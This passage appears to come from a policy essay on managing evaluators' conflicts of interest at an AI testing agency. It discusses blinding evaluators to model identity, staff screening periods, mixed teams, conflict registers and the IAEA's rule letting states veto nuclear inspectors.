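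If a tester can talk to the model, an even simpler method is to ask it what it is and who trained it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that these questions identified 64 private models from 10 providers on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from unnamed models. Another 14 remained unidentified. The agency could filter out answers that reveal the developer, but a determined tester could ask less direct questions.

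A model's identity is easier to hide from an evaluator who grades a test than from one who runs it. One evaluator could carry out the attack, and a second could read a rewritten transcript and decide which steps the model had completed. The rewriting would have to leave computer commands intact, since a paraphrased command may no longer work, and those commands could still show habits that identify the model.

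Pardasani and Singh would also have graders commit to their scores before learning whose answers they graded. The grader first submits a hash, a code calculated from the score and a secret random value, to a shared ledger. After learning the model's identity, she reveals the score and the secret value, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. A public agency could probably get the same benefit from a dated record held by another office. Either method would show that nobody changed the score afterwards, but the grader might still have guessed the model's identity while grading.

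A different kind of blinding helps with confidential information. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an evaluator ran private test questions on a Google model inside secure hardware. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluator could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This setup would prevent a developer from learning the questions while the test runs, but an evaluator who already knew them could still leak them, as Wada leaked the inspection list. Everyone knew the model was Google's, so the setup would not reduce favouritism.

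### Changing who measures and who decides

Many countries already separate testing from regulation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that institutes can work more closely with developers if other agencies hold the power to regulate, and can then advise those agencies on risks. It also says that keeping expertise and regulatory power in one place may have benefits.

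The separation protects better against an evaluator's hostility to a developer than against favouritism, because a regulator can ask for an attack to be repeated but cannot see one that the evaluator chose not to try.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* goes further and would divide the work among several bodies. One decides which organizations are qualified, another assigns and pays them, and neither carries out evaluations. A public testing body could do this on a small scale by having an official outside the testing team choose who works on each file. Otherwise, the team's manager may give a difficult test to the person she trusts most without considering where that person used to work.

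The paper also borrows an idea from forensic science that could help catch favouritism. Laboratories sometimes slip simulated cases into an examiner's ordinary work to see whether she solves them. A testing body could similarly give an evaluator a model with a known weakness and see whether she reports it. To measure favouritism rather than skill, the body would need versions that seemed to come from different developers, and the developers would probably have to help make them. With so few evaluators, collecting enough results to learn much about any one person would also take years.

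Mixed teams rely on colleagues to notice each other's biases. A former employee of one developer tests a model with someone from a rival and someone with no ties, and all three sign the result. The agency should choose the team deliberately. If the invented agency paired staff at random, an evaluator from the developer that supplied the most staff would have a 23 percent chance of getting a partner from the same company (9 of the other 39 staff).

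Even a well-chosen team may share some assumptions. The same proposals warn of an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators and developers' employees, who often know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways. People from three developers can correct for each other's company loyalties and still all overlook a danger that none of those companies takes seriously. Mixed teams also increase the risk that secrets leak, because former employees of competing companies spend weeks discussing how safeguards fail.

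### Exceptions, leaders and borrowed staff

When no unconflicted specialist is available, the agency can authorize a conflicted one and say so publicly. Charnock and colleagues support a similar approach for evaluators who work inside developers' offices. They consider it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because so few people have the necessary skills. They would rather see conflicts disclosed and managed in proportion to the risk.

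*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, and notes that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies. A register lets a competitor or journalist check whether the agency made an exception and ask why. It doesn't make the evaluator less biased, so the agency would still need somebody to repeat part of her work.

In a small office, even an anonymous count of testers may identify someone. If the agency reports that one tester recently worked for the smallest of the five developers, and only two people in the office did, colleagues and the developer can easily guess who that tester is. The agency could instead report only the total number of testers with recent ties to any company in the comparison, which would give outsiders less information but protect the individuals better.

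Strict rules limit an agency's staffing less if they apply only to leaders, because there are fewer of them. An agency could require the people who design comparisons, settle scoring disputes and approve reports to have no recent ties to any developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar rule for private regulatory bodies, whose boards would exclude employees with recent industry experience. But if the invented agency needed five such leaders, it would have only five other people without ties to do the testing when everyone was new.

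The same proposal suggests a legal limit on the share of staff with industry experience. With a limit of half, the invented agency would have to hire 20 more people from elsewhere to keep its 30 recruits from developers. It would then have 30 people available for a five-company file even if every recruit were new. At $250,000 each, the extra staff would cost $5 million a year, half the budget of the US testing center. Alternatively, the agency could lose 20 of the 30 recruits, along with much of its knowledge of how frontier models are built.

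Rules can also depend on what the recruit did at her old company. California, like Vermont, accepts a screen for a lawyer who changes firms only if she took no substantial part in the earlier matter, as the Bar Association of San Francisco explains. A testing body could likewise keep the engineer who built a model's safeguards off all work on that model for two years, but allow someone from the company's billing department to work on it after six months. This would leave more staff available than a single long period would, but probably not many more, because few evaluators are likely to come from jobs like billing.

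When a screen bars all of an agency's specialists in a subject, the simplest answer may be to borrow one from a university or another government's testing body. If two borrowed specialists joined a team of four, the risk that a two-year screen bars everyone would fall from 6 percent to under 2 percent, assuming they were as likely to have a conflict as the agency's own staff. Choosing people without ties to developers would help more, but they are scarce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with developers' staff and contractors.

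Competition for the people a testing body would like to borrow is likely to grow, because audit firms will want them too. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, and the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies.

An agency should check a borrowed official's earlier career as well as her current post. In legal ethics, when a lawyer moves between two public agencies, the second agency is not required to screen the lawyer as a private firm would be, according to a comment in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.11 Special Conflicts of Interest for Former and Current Government Officers*. But an evaluator on loan from a foreign government may have left a developer six months earlier. She also takes home what she learns, and developers may object to a second government seeing an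 unreleased model.

### Inspectors whom governments can reject

An international testing body could recruit from many countries, which should make it easier to find people without ties to a developer. But governments might insist on a say in who tests their companies' models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already gives states a say in who inspects them.

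The IAEA's standard safeguards text requires the agency to get a state's consent for each inspector it sends there. The agency's head must propose each inspector in writing, and the state has 30 days to reply, according to the text quoted by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). The state can object then or at any later time. Thirty days would be too long for an AI test with results due within a week, so a testing body would need governments to approve a list of evaluators in advance.

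In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they were among the agency's most experienced, with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", and that Iran had removed about a third of the core group assigned to the country. He condemned the decision as disproportionate but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. Dawn reported that states can generally veto inspectors, though the agency thought Iran had gone beyond normal practice.

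Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). It did not present the exclusion as a judgment on the inspectors' conduct. The removed inspectors were French and German, according to *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim. An inspector can do nothing about an objection to her government's actions, whereas an evaluator can sell her shares or wait for her screening period to end.

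Suppose governments rejected a third of the invented agency's evaluators, regardless of where they used to work. The number available for a five-company file would fall from 30 to 20 with a one-year screen, and from 20 to about 13 with a two-year screen. If everyone were new, about 7 would remain. The chance that a subject had none of its four specialists available would rise from 0.4 to 6 percent under the one-year screen, and from 6 to 20 percent under the two-year screen.

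A comparison of American and Chinese models could exclude even more staff, because each government might reject the other's nationals. An office of 40 with 12 Americans and 8 Chinese would then have 20 people left, some of whom would also be screened out as former employees of the developers concerned. The screen would remove somewhat fewer additional people than it otherwise would, since many who have worked for American developers are presumably American and would already be excluded.

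An inspected party can also abuse a veto in a way that it cannot abuse a screen. It gains most by rejecting the inspector who knows most, and Iran's choice fits that pattern, whatever the motive. The American Bar Association's rule on lawyers who change firms is a safer model, because a former client's objection to a screen does not by itself remove anyone. An international testing body could similarly let governments and developers submit objections with reasons, and have an independent official decide on them before the next model arrives.
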